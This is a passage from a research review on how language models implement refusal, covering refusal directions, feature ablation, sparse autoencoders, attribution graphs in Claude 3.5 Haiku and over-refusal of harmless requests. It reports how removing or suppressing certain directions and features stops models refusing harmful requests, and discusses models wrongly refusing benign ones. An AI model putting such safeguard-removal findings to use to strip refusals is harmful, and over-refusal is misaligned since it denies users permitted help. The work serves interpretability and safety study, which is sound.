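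This is good evidence against the view that only one direction controls refusal, but much weaker evidence that the model has several evaluators. The independence test checks whether two directions affect each other, so they can pass it even if both affect the same readout. For example, a poison detector and a defamation detector with a shared readout would pass, because removing one detector's output doesn't change the other's.

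A shared evaluator could also pass this test. Suppose a model assesses harm once, in an early layer, and two later components each send that assessment to the readout. Removing one component's output would leave the other's intact, so the directions would be independent even though both depended on a single assessment.

Two features of the search make a common readout hard to rule out. Wollschläger and colleagues enforced independence only over the first 90 percent of layers, because applying it closer to the output constrained the model's answers too much, so the signals could converge in the remaining layers and still pass the test. They also optimised all the directions towards the same example responses, which they had produced using the averaged direction. They acknowledge that these shared targets may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

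The directions have no labels such as "poison" or "defamation", but one result suggests that they differ in which prompts they affect. When the researchers drew a few directions from the cone in Gemma 2 2B and kept whichever worked best on each prompt, they did better than when they used one direction and sampled the same number of answers. This could reflect separate detectors for separate harms or, equally, differences in the prompts' wording or length. Removing each independent direction in turn and comparing the effects across categories of harm would help distinguish these explanations.

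The model seems at least able to use these directions in ordinary processing. An optimised direction might lie in a region that no text activates, in which case studying its effects would teach us little about how the model normally refuses. Wollschläger and colleagues found that changing the text of a prompt could substantially reduce the presence of the first independent direction. They had to search for such text, however, so the direction may not vary much in everyday use.

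### Redundancy, exceptions and the effect of training

Arditi and colleagues removed their direction at every layer, so their result doesn't show which layers the refusal signal depends on. If many layers write or copy the signal, it may not depend on any one of them. Averaged directions from several layers did no better than a single direction, which suggests that they capture much the same signal at different depths. Finding a refusal direction at many layers is therefore not evidence of many detectors.

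The weights also contain redundancy. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compares two methods of ranking a network's neurons by their importance to refusal. In four models, the two methods' top 1 percent of neurons overlapped by only 3 to 6 percent, compared with about 0.5 percent for a random choice. Yet editing either set was enough to install refusal. Many different sets of neurons can apparently produce refusal, so it is risky to call any one set "the" refusal mechanism.

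The same comparison found some grouping by subject. In a Qwen 3 model, the neurons selected for hate and for crime overlapped by about 45 percent, and those for medical and for legal requests by about 29 percent, but the overlap between either of the first two subjects and either of the last two was at most 13 percent. A single evaluator used equally for all four subjects would not obviously produce these groups. However, the experiment added refusal by editing the model, so it shows where refusal can be added and is only indirect evidence about how an ordinary chat model assesses requests.

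The original result does not hold in at least one model. Reblitz-Richardson looked for a refusal direction in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before answering. A direction measured at the end of the prompt turned only 4 percent of refusals on new requests into coherent answers, and one measured at the last token of the reasoning produced none. A third, averaged over the reasoning, stopped 88 percent of refusals, but only by making the model incoherent.

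Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in this model is distributed and has no single bottleneck. Tracing the refusal signal in OLMo 3, another open model, to the attention components that write it led to a similar conclusion. A fourth direction might still work where the three candidates failed, but their failure shows that the method used on the 13 earlier models doesn't automatically carry over to a reasoning model. The failure doesn't favour many detectors over a single evaluator, since one assessment of harm could reach the output by many routes.

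The number of directions that control refusal may depend partly on how developers write their training examples. According to *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026), refusal becomes nearly one-dimensional when the refusals in the training data open with the same few words. These examples all train the model to produce the same opening, so training changes the activations mainly along a few directions. Training on refusals with more varied openings can spread those changes over more directions, which makes removing a single direction less effective at stopping refusals.

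If this is right, refusal could be controlled by only a few directions because the model's training data contained thousands of refusals that began "I'm sorry", regardless of how the model recognises harm. Two models could assess requests in the same way and still differ in how many directions control refusal, so the number of directions would be poor evidence of how many evaluators a model has.

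*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) directly addresses whether refusals come from separate mechanisms or a common readout, using two groups of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 9B. Strengthening one group made the model respond to ordinary prompts in the language of content safety, and strengthening the other made it deflect them with remarks about itself. At layer 20, removing a group mainly affected its own kind of refusal. That would happen if the model had two separate refusal circuits, but also if two classifiers fed one shared refuser.

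To decide between these, the paper repeated the removal at other layers. The separation persisted to layer 31, which the paper takes as support for two circuits. However, removing the content-safety features there also increased compliance with self-referential requests by 0.65 on the experiment's scale (interval 0.05 to 1.35). A shared refuser would produce some overlap late in the network if the two signals met there. Even two fully separate circuits would not count against a shared evaluator of harm, because a model can deflect a question about itself without judging it harmful.

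The same experiment also shows that a model can stop using the standard wording of a refusal and still recognize danger. With the content-safety features removed at layer 31, some responses changed from "I cannot provide instructions" to warnings that the request was dangerous or that sarin is highly toxic. A score based on stock phrases could count these responses as non-refusals.

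## Eleven kinds of refusal that respond to the same control

Chat models decline many harmless requests. If a user asks for a translation of an attached letter but attaches nothing, the model will say it can't see a letter, and a text-only model asked to draw a portrait will say it can't draw. A model doesn't need to assess harm to give these replies, so anything they share with a refusal to write hate speech probably has more to do with refusing than with harm.

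*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares both kinds of refusal, mainly in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B Instruct. The researchers built eleven sets of prompts from four public collections and computed a difference-in-means direction for each set, using 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 benign ones. They recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, which for Gemma meant the token just before the reply.

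Seven of the sets concern safety or policy. They cover hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics and advice that calls for a professional (all from a collection called SorryBench), general harmful requests from WildGuardMix, requests with safety concerns from CoCoNot, and unsafe requests from XSTest. The other four sets, all from CoCoNot, involve no particular harm:

- incomplete requests, which leave out something the model needs
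- indeterminate requests, which are too ambiguous to answer
- unsupported requests, such as transcribing a recording
- "humanizing" requests, which treat the model as if it had a body or a personal history

The paper calls the XSTest set "over-refusal", which normally means refusing harmless requests. But according to its appendix, the refused prompts are XSTest's unsafe ones, and the benign prompts are safe ones that resemble them on the surface. The resulting direction should therefore capture what distinguishes an unsafe request from a harmless lookalike.

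### How similar the directions are

In Gemma, the directions for hate speech and crime have a cosine similarity of 0.917, while the similarity between those for XSTest and incomplete requests is −0.062. Typical pairs have similarities between 0.4 and 0.6. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because directions computed from separate samples of the same category had average similarities of about 0.96 to 0.99. The paper concludes that different kinds of refusal have distinct but related directions.

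But a cosine of 0.5 is weak evidence that two directions are related. Ten of the eleven directions subtract benign prompts drawn from the same pool, which is why unrelated categories reached 0.5 in network C. XSTest supplies its own benign prompts, so its cosines should be compared with 0 instead. The lowest figure in the matrix therefore indicates roughly no similarity.

The source of the prompts also seems to matter. Averaging each safety direction's cosines with the four harmless categories gives the following figures:

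| Safety direction | Source of refused prompts | Source of benign prompts | Average cosine with the four harmless categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety concerns | CoCoNot | WildGuardMix | 0.64 |
| Professional advice | SorryBench | WildGuardMix | 0.56 |
| Hate speech | SorryBench | WildGuardMix | 0.47 |
| Crime | SorryBench | WildGuardMix | 0.47 |
| Inappropriate topics | SorryBench | WildGuardMix | 0.43 |
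| General harmful requests | WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 0.24 |
| Unsafe requests with safe lookalikes | XSTest | XSTest | 0.12 |

The safety set with the highest figure comes from the same collection as the four harmless categories. In the two sets with the lowest figures, the refused and benign prompts share a source. When the sources differ, several directions can look alike because they all contain the same difference in style between the collections. This may explain much of the apparent resemblance between refusing hate speech and asking for missing details.

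The XSTest direction provides better evidence that different harms have something in common. Its cosine similarity is 0.72 with the crime direction and 0.61 with the hate speech direction, even though it shares neither a collection nor a benign pool with them. Alarming vocabulary is an unlikely explanation, because XSTest's safe prompts also contain alarming words, such as "annihilate" in a question about bed bugs. The similarity could come from a general assessment of harm, from an aggregator, or from a plan to use the usual style of a safety refusal in the reply the model is about to write.

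Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled for style more carefully. They wrote 213 groups of four prompts that share a topic and a format. In each group, one prompt asks for information the model cannot have, such as the phone number of a fictional person, and another asks for something it should not provide. The other two are closely matched versions of these that the model can answer. In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. A shared pool of benign prompts can't explain this similarity, because each direction has its own matched controls.

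This supports a common refusal signal, but the unknowable requests resemble harmful ones. Their topics include access to personal data and abuse of computer systems, and privacy concerns might make a model hesitate to look for a fictional person's phone number. A request to translate a missing letter would be a cleaner comparison.

### Adding a direction

To test the directions, the researchers used 200 prompts, 50 each of harmful prompts that the unmodified model refuses, harmful prompts that it answers, benign prompts that it refuses and benign prompts that it answers. They steered Gemma along each direction at several strengths and used a classifier called WildGuard to identify which responses were refusals.

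| Steering strength | Harmful prompts refused: seven safety directions | Harmful prompts refused: four other directions | Benign prompts refused: seven safety directions | Benign prompts refused: four other directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93–97% | 89–95% | 21–29% | 20–24% |
| 30 | 95–99% | 91–96% | 56–82% | 38–40% |
| 60 | 99–100% | 94–100% | 96–100% | 47–71% |
| 100 | 100% | 98–100% | 98–100% | 88–97% |

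At the highest strength, Gemma refuses nearly everything whichever direction the researchers add. They describe this as a single control that raises refusal of harmful and benign prompts together, but acknowledge in an appendix that the directions have nearly the same effect only at high strength. At moderate strengths, the directions from the four harmless categories cause far fewer refusals of benign prompts than the others do.

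The unmodified model's refusal rates are less clear. By design, it should refuse half of the harmful prompts and half of the benign ones. But Gemma's refusal rates for benign prompts at strength 10 are well below half, and in a similar table for Llama, the unmodified rates are 44 and 26 percent. The differences between directions are therefore more reliable than the size of any increase over the unmodified model.

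Llama also has an exception, the direction for incomplete requests. At the strength used for the main comparison, it caused refusal of only 65 percent of harmful prompts and 70 percent of benign ones, while most of Llama's directions caused refusal of at least 90 percent of both.

The directions more clearly affect the wording of refusals. When the researchers steered the model with the "humanizing" direction and asked how to steal money from an old lady, it replied that it was an AI and could not act in the real world. With the direction for incomplete requests, it said that it didn't understand and asked for more context. With the crime direction, it said that stealing is wrong.

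These differences could reflect the subjects of the original prompts. To check, the researchers had a language model rewrite 32 prompts at a time to invite a different kind of refusal while keeping the same subject. They then rebuilt the direction and steered Gemma on 50 harmful prompts. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's capabilities, refusals that cited its limited abilities or its being an AI rose from 6 to 26. Three rewrites towards safety raised safety refusals only from 26 to between 30 and 33, and two other rewrites had no measurable effect. The directions evidently contain some information about the grounds for refusing, though only one of the six results is large.

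### Removing a direction

Adding a direction is a much less demanding test than removing one. Suppose refusal depends on one number, which is 1 for a request that the model refuses, and a category's direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the axis of that number. Adding 10 units of the direction raises the number by 5, and adding 100 raises it by 50, so any partly aligned direction will cause refusal if enough of it is added. But if the refused request has no other component along the direction, removing the direction lowers the number only from 1 to 0.75, because the reduction is the square of the cosine. Eleven quite different directions can therefore all cause refusal when added, even if removing any one of them has very little effect.

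This is close to what happened in Gemma. The researchers removed each category's direction in turn and tested the model on 227 requests that it normally refuses, covering all eleven categories. Removing the crime direction stopped 14 percent of the refusals, and removing any other direction stopped no more than about 3 percent. The researchers treat this as strong evidence that refusal involves several directions.

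Removing the hate-speech direction stopped 0.4 percent of refusals, a single request, so it can hardly have affected even the refusal of hate speech. Since the removal failed on its own category, its lack of effect on other categories is weak evidence for many separate detectors.

The results for Qwen 7B, an older chat model, were very different. Removing the XSTest direction stopped 92 percent of refusals overall and 81 percent of refusals in the four harmless categories. This direction was computed entirely from unsafe requests and their safe lookalikes, but it also controls most refusals of requests that are merely incomplete or unsupported. This is fairly good evidence for a common readout in Qwen, and it shows that the answer can vary a lot between models.

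Directions built from a mixture of all eleven kinds gave intermediate results. Across five random selections of prompts, removing such a direction stopped an average of 35 percent of refusals in Qwen 7B, 38 percent in Llama and 46 percent in Gemma. In Qwen the results ranged from 17 to 64 percent. On average, the effect is much weaker than the paper's general statement that a mixed direction broadly suppresses refusal would suggest.

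The researchers also removed one general safety direction and tested each category separately. Gemma then refused none of the requests about crime, hate speech or inappropriate topics, but still refused 34 to 45 percent of requests in the four harmless categories. The paper infers that these remaining refusals rely on additional components, which would mean that some refusals don't depend on the channel that carries safety refusals.

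Llama's results depend on the version of the paper. An earlier version reported that Llama still refused 42 percent of crime requests and 43 percent of hate-speech requests after a direction was removed, which suggested that one direction accounted for much less of its refusal. The revised version gives 11 and 2 percent. Llama still refused 43 percent of CoCoNot's requests with safety concerns and 49 percent of the indeterminate ones. The researchers chose the test prompts based on what Gemma refuses, so these figures do not measure how much Llama's own refusal rates changed.

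Some of the remaining "refusals" may not be refusals. When the model was asked where to take a friend for dinner and replied with questions about the friend's tastes, the WildGuard classifier counted the response as a refusal. Human annotators disagreed about such cases. A model could ask for details missing from a request without using any refusal mechanism.

### The shared features

The paper attributes the common effect of steering to a core of shared features. The researchers applied sparse autoencoders, each with a dictionary of 16,384 features, to layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma. For each of the eleven sets, they ranked the features by how much more often each was active on refused prompts than on answered benign ones, and kept the top 1,000.

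At the three layers, 591, 517 and 421 features appeared in all eleven lists, out of roughly 1,400 to 1,600 that appeared in at least one. The paper concludes that different kinds of refusal reuse a core set of features, along with many others specific to particular subjects and styles. The core shrinks in later layers.

The revised paper raises the three counts to about 878, 893 and 882, but these contradict its other tables. Those tables show a pair of lists at each layer with only 787, 767 and 731 features in common, respectively, and all eleven lists can't share more features than any two of them do. The original counts are consistent with those tables.

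The lists overlap heavily, but the overlap does not follow the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. At layer 20, the hate-speech list shares 951 features with the crime list and 951 with the list for indeterminate requests. At layer 9, it shares more with the list for "humanizing" requests (963) than with the crime list (913). If the lists mainly reflected an assessment of harm, the hate-speech list should overlap more with the crime list than with the list for indeterminate requests.

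The lists may be too long to show such a difference. Few features are active at once, so a list of 1,000 probably includes many that barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. Ten of the sets also use the same benign pool, which makes their rankings more alike.

Steering with only the top ten features from each set gives some evidence that the features affect behaviour. When the researchers steered Gemma with a direction built from each set's top ten, it refused 71 to 100 percent of harmful prompts and 65 to 100 percent of benign ones. Random features had a much weaker effect. In Llama, however, the crime features caused refusal of 98 percent of benign prompts but only 59 percent of harmful ones, which is hard to explain if steering adds an assessment of harm.

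The labels on individual features fit a common readout somewhat better. GPT-4 labelled each feature from the prompts that activated it most strongly. It gave feature 7137 a label about missing inputs when the researchers pooled all the data, one about malware and doxxing (publishing someone's private details) on the crime prompts, and one about transcribing attached media on the unsupported requests. These requests have little in common except that the model declines them.

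### A common readout or a common assessment

The four harmless categories suggest that the core does not track harm alone. A feature that did would be active on requests for hate speech and help with crimes, but it should not distinguish a request with a missing attachment from an ordinary benign request. It would therefore be absent from at least one of the eleven lists, and so from the core. The core might represent a decision to decline, or something broader, such as that something is wrong with the request. On this evidence, the core is more likely to belong to the readout than to an assessment of harm.

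A model could have such a readout whether it uses a shared evaluator or a patchwork of detectors. In either case, a separate process that detects missing information would feed the same final signal. To find an assessment of harm, we would need to look for features that appear in all seven safety lists but in none of the other four.

There is also evidence that refusals don't all look the same inside the model, as they would with a very simple readout. In Gemma, the direction for refused harmful prompts had a cosine of only about 0.10 with the direction for benign prompts that the model refuses by mistake. If the decision to refuse dominated the activations at this point, the two directions should have been much closer. But mistaken refusals seem to be a mixed group. A direction based on 23 of them from XSTest had a cosine of 0.53 with the harmful-refusal direction and only 0.15 with the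 direction for mistaken refusals in the larger dataset.

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) found a similar partial overlap in Llama 3.1 8B in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*. They studied cases where the model refuses a legitimate task because of its content, such as translating an alarming sentence into French. The direction for these mistaken refusals varied by task and had a cosine of 0.41 with the direction for refusing harmful requests. Removing the direction for refusing harmful requests reduced both kinds of refusal, but reduced correct refusals more.

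Son and colleagues propose a different order of events, in which a common mechanism first commits the model to refusing and later layers specify the reason. Their probe trained on safety refusals correctly classified 80 to 86 percent of the prompts in the knowledge comparison. A probe trained on knowledge refusals correctly classified only 58 to 63 percent in the safety comparison, where guessing would give 50. This gap may be partly due to the difficulty of the safety comparison, since even probes trained on it reached only 82 to 86 percent.

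If the model commits to refusing before it identifies the reason, that would be evidence against a patchwork of detectors, in which the separate detectors act first. But Son and colleagues recorded the model only at the last token of each prompt. The model could have recognised a private address or a fictional name several tokens earlier, and attention could then have carried a general signal to the last token.

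*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* has the same limitation. It describes its features as belonging to the point where the model commits to a response, and leaves earlier positions to future work. Chat prompts have formatting tokens between the user's last word and the reply, so a measurement just before the reply may come after the refusal is already determined.

A more decisive experiment would record activations at the end of the user's words, layer by layer, and look for a state that appears for requests involving hate speech, fraud and poison but not for requests with a missing attachment. If that state is an evaluator's assessment of harm or the output of an aggregator, a model with the state suppressed should stop refusing all three harmful requests but still ask for the missing attachment. If the model has a patchwork of separate detectors instead, the only state common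 to all three should be one that a missing attachment also produces. Asking the model, with the state suppressed, whether each request is wrong would help distinguish an evaluator from an aggregator.

Measuring earlier also makes the wording of the prompts more important. Maskey and colleagues' probe distinguished correct from mistaken refusals almost perfectly at the first layer, but they suspect that it had learned differences between the datasets. Each harmful request would therefore need a harmless counterpart with nearly the same words, like those in the groups of four that Son and colleagues wrote. It would also need an incomplete request on the same subject.

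## Attribution graphs of a harmful request in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A measurement taken just before the reply may come too late to show how a model recognised a harm. Attribution graphs can show earlier steps because they trace contributions from the first word of a refusal back to the words of the request. Lindsey and colleagues made such graphs for requests that Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses, and found that features for particular harms feed into more general features for harmful requests. The aggregator hypothesis predicts this arrangement, and no other experiment shows it so directly. But several choices in building a graph could make a model look more or less unified than it is.

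### How researchers build the graph

The graphs depend on *transcoders*, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored as a tool for tracing circuits. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations, whereas a transcoder takes the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output using a few features. Researchers can then calculate how strongly one feature affects another.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the version used for Haiku, the *cross-layer transcoder*. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The Haiku transcoder has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token on average. Its reconstruction error is 21.7 percent, so it misses a substantial part of what the MLPs do.

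Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a *replacement model*, whose errors build up from layer to layer. In a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. It copies the original model's *attention patterns*, which set how much information each position takes from each earlier one, and adds back whatever the features failed to reconstruct. These additions guarantee that the local model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach the output by the same steps.

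The nodes of an attribution graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the likely next tokens and the *error nodes*, which stand for the parts added back. An edge from one feature to another gives a direct contribution:

> contribution = activation of the source × weight from source to target

A feature's input is the sum of the contributions to it, and the feature becomes active if that sum exceeds a threshold. Suppose a bleach feature with an activation of 3 connects to a feature for dangerous mixtures with a weight of 0.5, and an ammonia feature with an activation of 2 connects to it with a weight of 0.75. Each contributes 1.5, for a total of 3. If the threshold is 2, the bleach and ammonia features together activate the dangerous mixtures feature, but neither does so alone.

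Error nodes contribute to features but have no incoming edges, so tracing stops at them. When Haiku refused a garbled, misspelled request for malicious software, nearly all the nodes over the prompt were error nodes, so the researchers could not find where the refusal came from.

A full graph can have millions of edges. An automatic pruning step cuts the number of nodes by about a factor of ten while losing about 20 percent of the behaviour explained. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group the important ones by hand into *supernodes*. The published diagrams show mostly these groups.

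### From two cleaning products to a refusal

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Haiku will advertise either product alone but refuses to advertise the combination, which produces a toxic gas. Its refusals usually begin "I apologize", so the researchers traced contributions back from the word "I".

In the graph, features for the words "bleach" and "ammonia" contribute to a group concerned with the dangers of mixing cleaning chemicals. That group, together with features that register a conversation between a human and an assistant, leads into a chain of three further groups:

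> bleach, ammonia → dangers of mixing them → harmful request from a human → assistant should refuse → say "I"

The graph also contains features for an assistant warning a user. The dangers group supports them, but the assistant and refusal features suppress them. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that training pushed the model so strongly towards its standard refusal that the refusal displaces an otherwise appropriate warning.

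To test the graph, they suppressed one group at a time in the original model and recorded its reply.

| Group suppressed | Reply |
|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia | Haiku writes the advertisement, and adds a warning later |
| Harmful request | Haiku writes something closer to a public safety announcement |
| Human and assistant context | Haiku gives a warning immediately instead of refusing |

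The warning in the first case came late because the researchers suppressed the danger features over the prompt but not over the reply, where Haiku had written "bleach" and "ammonia".

The second result is the most direct evidence on whether the harmful-request group is an evaluator or an aggregator. Suppressing the group stopped the immediate refusal, but Haiku could still warn people about the gas. If refusals and warnings both came from one assessment of harm, suppressing that assessment should have weakened both. The group therefore seems to contribute to refusals but not to warnings, as an aggregator would.

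The dangers group affects both refusals and warnings, but it concerns only a few household chemicals, so neither group is broad enough to be an evaluative representation. A warning is also a weak substitute for a moral judgement, since a model can recite what it knows about chloramine without assessing anything. The researchers recorded only Haiku's reply, not a moral judgement of the request.

It is less clear that the harmful-request group is separate from the refusal signal. Lindsey and colleagues say that the boundaries between the three groups in the chain are fuzzy in practice. If the first group is the beginning of the decision to refuse, the same results would fit many detectors with a shared output.

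The size of the interventions is another reason for caution. "Suppressing" a group here means setting its features to negative multiples of their original activations, such as −2 or −3 times, because setting them to zero is often too weak to change the output. Ameisen and colleagues think zero is too weak because the features capture only part of each mechanism. But the model does not normally produce large negative values, and they could have effects that removing the features would not.

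A graph for a question about how to make a bomb has a similar shape. Features for bombs and for "make" together activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. These and the conversation features then activate a group of harmful-request features. In another case, the harmful-request features stayed weak even though weapon features were active, which suggests that they respond to requests for help with something dangerous and not simply to a dangerous subject.

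### How grouping by hand can create apparent unity

Both graphs contain a group of features for harmful requests, but the same features may not be active in both. The researchers chose the labels, and two groups can have the same label without sharing any features.

Suppose a model is a detector patchwork, with separate features for poison requests, defamation and stolen card numbers that each contribute directly to refusal. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes group features because they have similar outgoing connections, and these three would qualify. A researcher might reasonably label the group "harmful request", which would make the patchwork look like an aggregator. Suppressing the whole group would stop all three refusals and seem to confirm the label.

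Something similar happens with much simpler behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A diagram could still have shown the features active on different prompts as one "say during" group, making them look like a single variable. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a large dictionary can split a single variable in the model into several narrow features.

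Ameisen and colleagues likewise think that, in refusals, labels such as "harmful request" probably lump together features that do specialised jobs at different depths, and that the model probably combines information in ways their diagrams do not show. They base this on arithmetic, where they could plot every feature's activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Even there, they had thought a feature represented any sum ending in 5 when it was for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. Harmful requests can't be laid out on a grid, so such mistakes are much harder to catch.

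The researchers fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effects of the interventions, so they could not adjust a group until it gave the expected result. Even with this precaution, the patchwork in the example above would pass the test.

Later work still needs human judgement. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to Google's open model Gemma 3 4B, relies on human experts to derive the final circuit. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique that reduces the work of labelling groups. Groups formed automatically and consistently would be easier to compare between prompts, but clustering can also put separate detectors in the same group if they behave alike.

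### Features that recur across many harms

Lindsey and colleagues also looked for connections that do not depend on one prompt. A cross-layer transcoder has fixed weights between its features, so researchers can use them to find which features tend to activate a given feature across prompts. The team traced these connections backwards from a general harmful-request feature and found that the features feeding it often concerned specific harms. The published examples are assassination, criminals and blackmail. Tracing forwards from the same feature, they found refusal features in later layers.

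They then made attribution graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts from SorryBench and ranked the features by their average influence. Several dozen were consistently influential when Haiku refused, and these had strong connections to one another in the general weights.

This is better evidence for a common stage than the bleach and ammonia graph, because it concerns individual features that recur across prompts, and a shared label can't produce that recurrence. The features also seem to fall into two kinds. Those for particular harms, such as one for backdoors in computer security, are active mostly in ordinary text like that used in pretraining, the first phase of training, when a model learns to predict text. The general features are active on many kinds of harmful or inappropriate request, typically in conversations between a human and an assistant.

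> features for assassination, blackmail, backdoors → general harmful-request features → refusal features

That difference in context supports an aggregator over a shared evaluator. A general evaluator of harm should be active on a newspaper report of a poisoning as well as on a request for poison. These features respond mainly to requests made to an assistant, so they look much more specialised. Haiku could still have a broader evaluator elsewhere, but these features are not good candidates for it.

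Lindsey and colleagues compared what the several dozen influential features write into the network and found that their effects differ, clustering weakly into several semantic groups. They conclude that refusal is more complicated than a single linear yes-or-no classifier, which they note is consistent with findings that a cone describes refusal directions better than a single line does. This result would fit either one aggregator made of many overlapping features or a few aggregators for broad families of harm, which would be closer to a patchwork.

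The ranking could also have hidden narrow detectors, because sorting by average influence favours general features. Suppose a general feature has an influence of 0.02 on each of the 200 prompts, while a blackmail detector has an influence of 0.10 on ten prompts and none on the rest. The detector has five times the general feature's influence on those ten prompts, but its average over all 200 is only 0.005, a quarter of the general feature's. So the list is good evidence that general features exist, but it does little to show that no detectors for specific harms directly influence refusal.

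There is a related difficulty with the prompt-independent weights. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. To filter out these meaningless connections, the researchers multiply each weight by the source's average activation, giving more importance to the moments when the target is strongly active:

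> adjusted weight = weight × average(source × target) / average(target)

For example, suppose a harmful-request feature is equally active on ten tokens. A blackmail feature has an activation of 2 on eight of those tokens and a weight of 0.1, which gives an adjusted weight of 0.16. A second feature has an activation of 2 on one of the tokens and a weight of 0.5, which gives 0.10. The blackmail feature now ranks first, although its underlying weight is a fifth of the second feature's.

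Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment relies heavily on which features are active together and can promote extremely small weights. This matters for refusal because requests that involve blackmail are usually harmful, so a blackmail feature could rank highly even if its connection to the general feature were very slight. The adjusted weights also leave out effects that attention carries from one token to another, and in most requests the word that names the harm comes some way before the reply.

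Lindsey and colleagues found that dictionaries trained only on pretraining data had very few refusal features. They suggest that a model learns many separate categories of harm during pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects these to general harmful-request features that trigger refusal. If so, fine-tuning produced the aggregator.

The scarcity of refusal features only modestly supports that history. A dictionary learns features that help reconstruct its training data, and ordinary web text rarely contains an assistant declining a request, so a dictionary trained on it would have few refusal features even if the model had many. The history also has to be consistent with Arditi and colleagues' finding that refusal directions already separate harmful from harmless instructions in base models. It is consistent if those directions are averages of distinct harm features.

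### Attention, inactive features and the choice of cases

The graphs copy the model's attention patterns, so they show what information moves between positions but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows that Haiku answers "B" because of a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but it leaves out how the model knew that 1945 was correct, since that step happened when the model chose where to attend.

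An assessment of harm could be missing from the refusal graphs for the same reason. If some attention components attend more to harmful words than to harmless ones, the model has distinguished them before any harmful-request feature becomes active. The graph would show the word "ammonia" contributing to the refusal, but not why the model attended to that word. This is only a possibility, but it makes the absence of an evaluator from these graphs weak evidence that Haiku has none.

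Ameisen and colleagues suggest explaining attention through pairs of features, one at the position receiving information and one at the position supplying it, but the number of possible pairs makes this difficult. At least one paper, *Tracing attention computation through feature interactions*, follows up on this approach. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for building attribution graphs, cites it.

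The graphs also show only active features, although a feature's inactivity can explain a response. When Lindsey and colleagues made up the name Michael Batkin and asked which sport he plays, Haiku declined to answer. In the graph, "can't answer" features are active by default in a conversation, and features for familiar names suppress them. A graph for the same question about Michael Jordan would normally omit the suppressed features, so the researchers found them by comparing the two prompts. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* likewise computes effects only for features with non-zero activations.

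This makes it hard to study how mitigating facts affect refusal. A graph of Haiku writing an advertisement for bleach alone would not show whether the harmful-request features received too little input or something suppressed them. The same is true when a user explains that a threatening letter is for a play. A shared evaluator might weigh such facts against the signs of harm, but if Haiku complied, the graph would leave out the features that were outweighed. The adjusted weights don't solve this problem, because when one feature reliably suppresses another, the two are rarely active together.

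Publishing only the successful cases may also favour tidy mechanisms. A refusal that depends on twenty weak detectors would probably produce a more tangled graph than one that depends on a single clear chain, so researchers looking for clear examples would be more likely to leave it out. The analysis of 200 prompts is less prone to this bias because it doesn't require each graph to be readable.

### Checking the graphs against the model

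Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions in the original model. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and compared the change in later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs usually identify which connections matter most.

However, the local replacement model becomes less accurate as effects pass through more layers. When the researchers made the same small changes in the 18-layer model and in its local replacement, the resulting changes in activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over subsequent layers. The route from the dangers of mixing chemicals to a refusal has several steps, so this decline may well affect it.

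Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is also automatic, because Lindsey and colleagues hold the network at its altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects before that layer match the graph. They also often choose the layer that gives the largest effect. They therefore regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. By that standard, the change from a refusal to a safety announcement is stronger evidence than the drop in any feature's activation.

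Cross-layer transcoders may also make the route from input to output look shorter than it is. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, a report on a one-week research project, tested them on a toy network whose true circuit was known. The transcoders could replace a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same behaviour, and the usual penalty for using many features favoured this replacement. The evidence from real language models is preliminary. Ameisen and colleagues describe a milder case, in which ordinary transcoders showed a path of seven Copenhagen features in successive layers, while a cross-layer transcoder reduced them all to features in the first layer.

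If this happened to a shared evaluator, the graph might show poison and defamation each contributing directly to refusal and omit their common assessment, making the evaluator look like separate detectors. This error cannot easily explain the general harmful-request features in Haiku, because it removes intermediate steps rather than adding them. But it could have removed a broader assessment that came earlier.

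Researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and other organisations have since replicated and extended the method in work published on Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) traced a refusal circuit in Qwen2.5 7B with a different kind of graph. The nodes in this graph are the outputs of whole attention and MLP components, so it includes attention and nobody has to label or group features.

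They used Arditi and colleagues' method to find a refusal direction at layer 15. They removed the activation along that direction and ranked about 261,000 connections between earlier components by how much each helped to restore it. They then disrupted the 3,000 highest-ranked connections and measured the *refusal log-odds*, which are positive when the model is more likely than not to begin with a refusal.

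| Condition | Average refusal log-odds on 64 harmful prompts |
|---|---|
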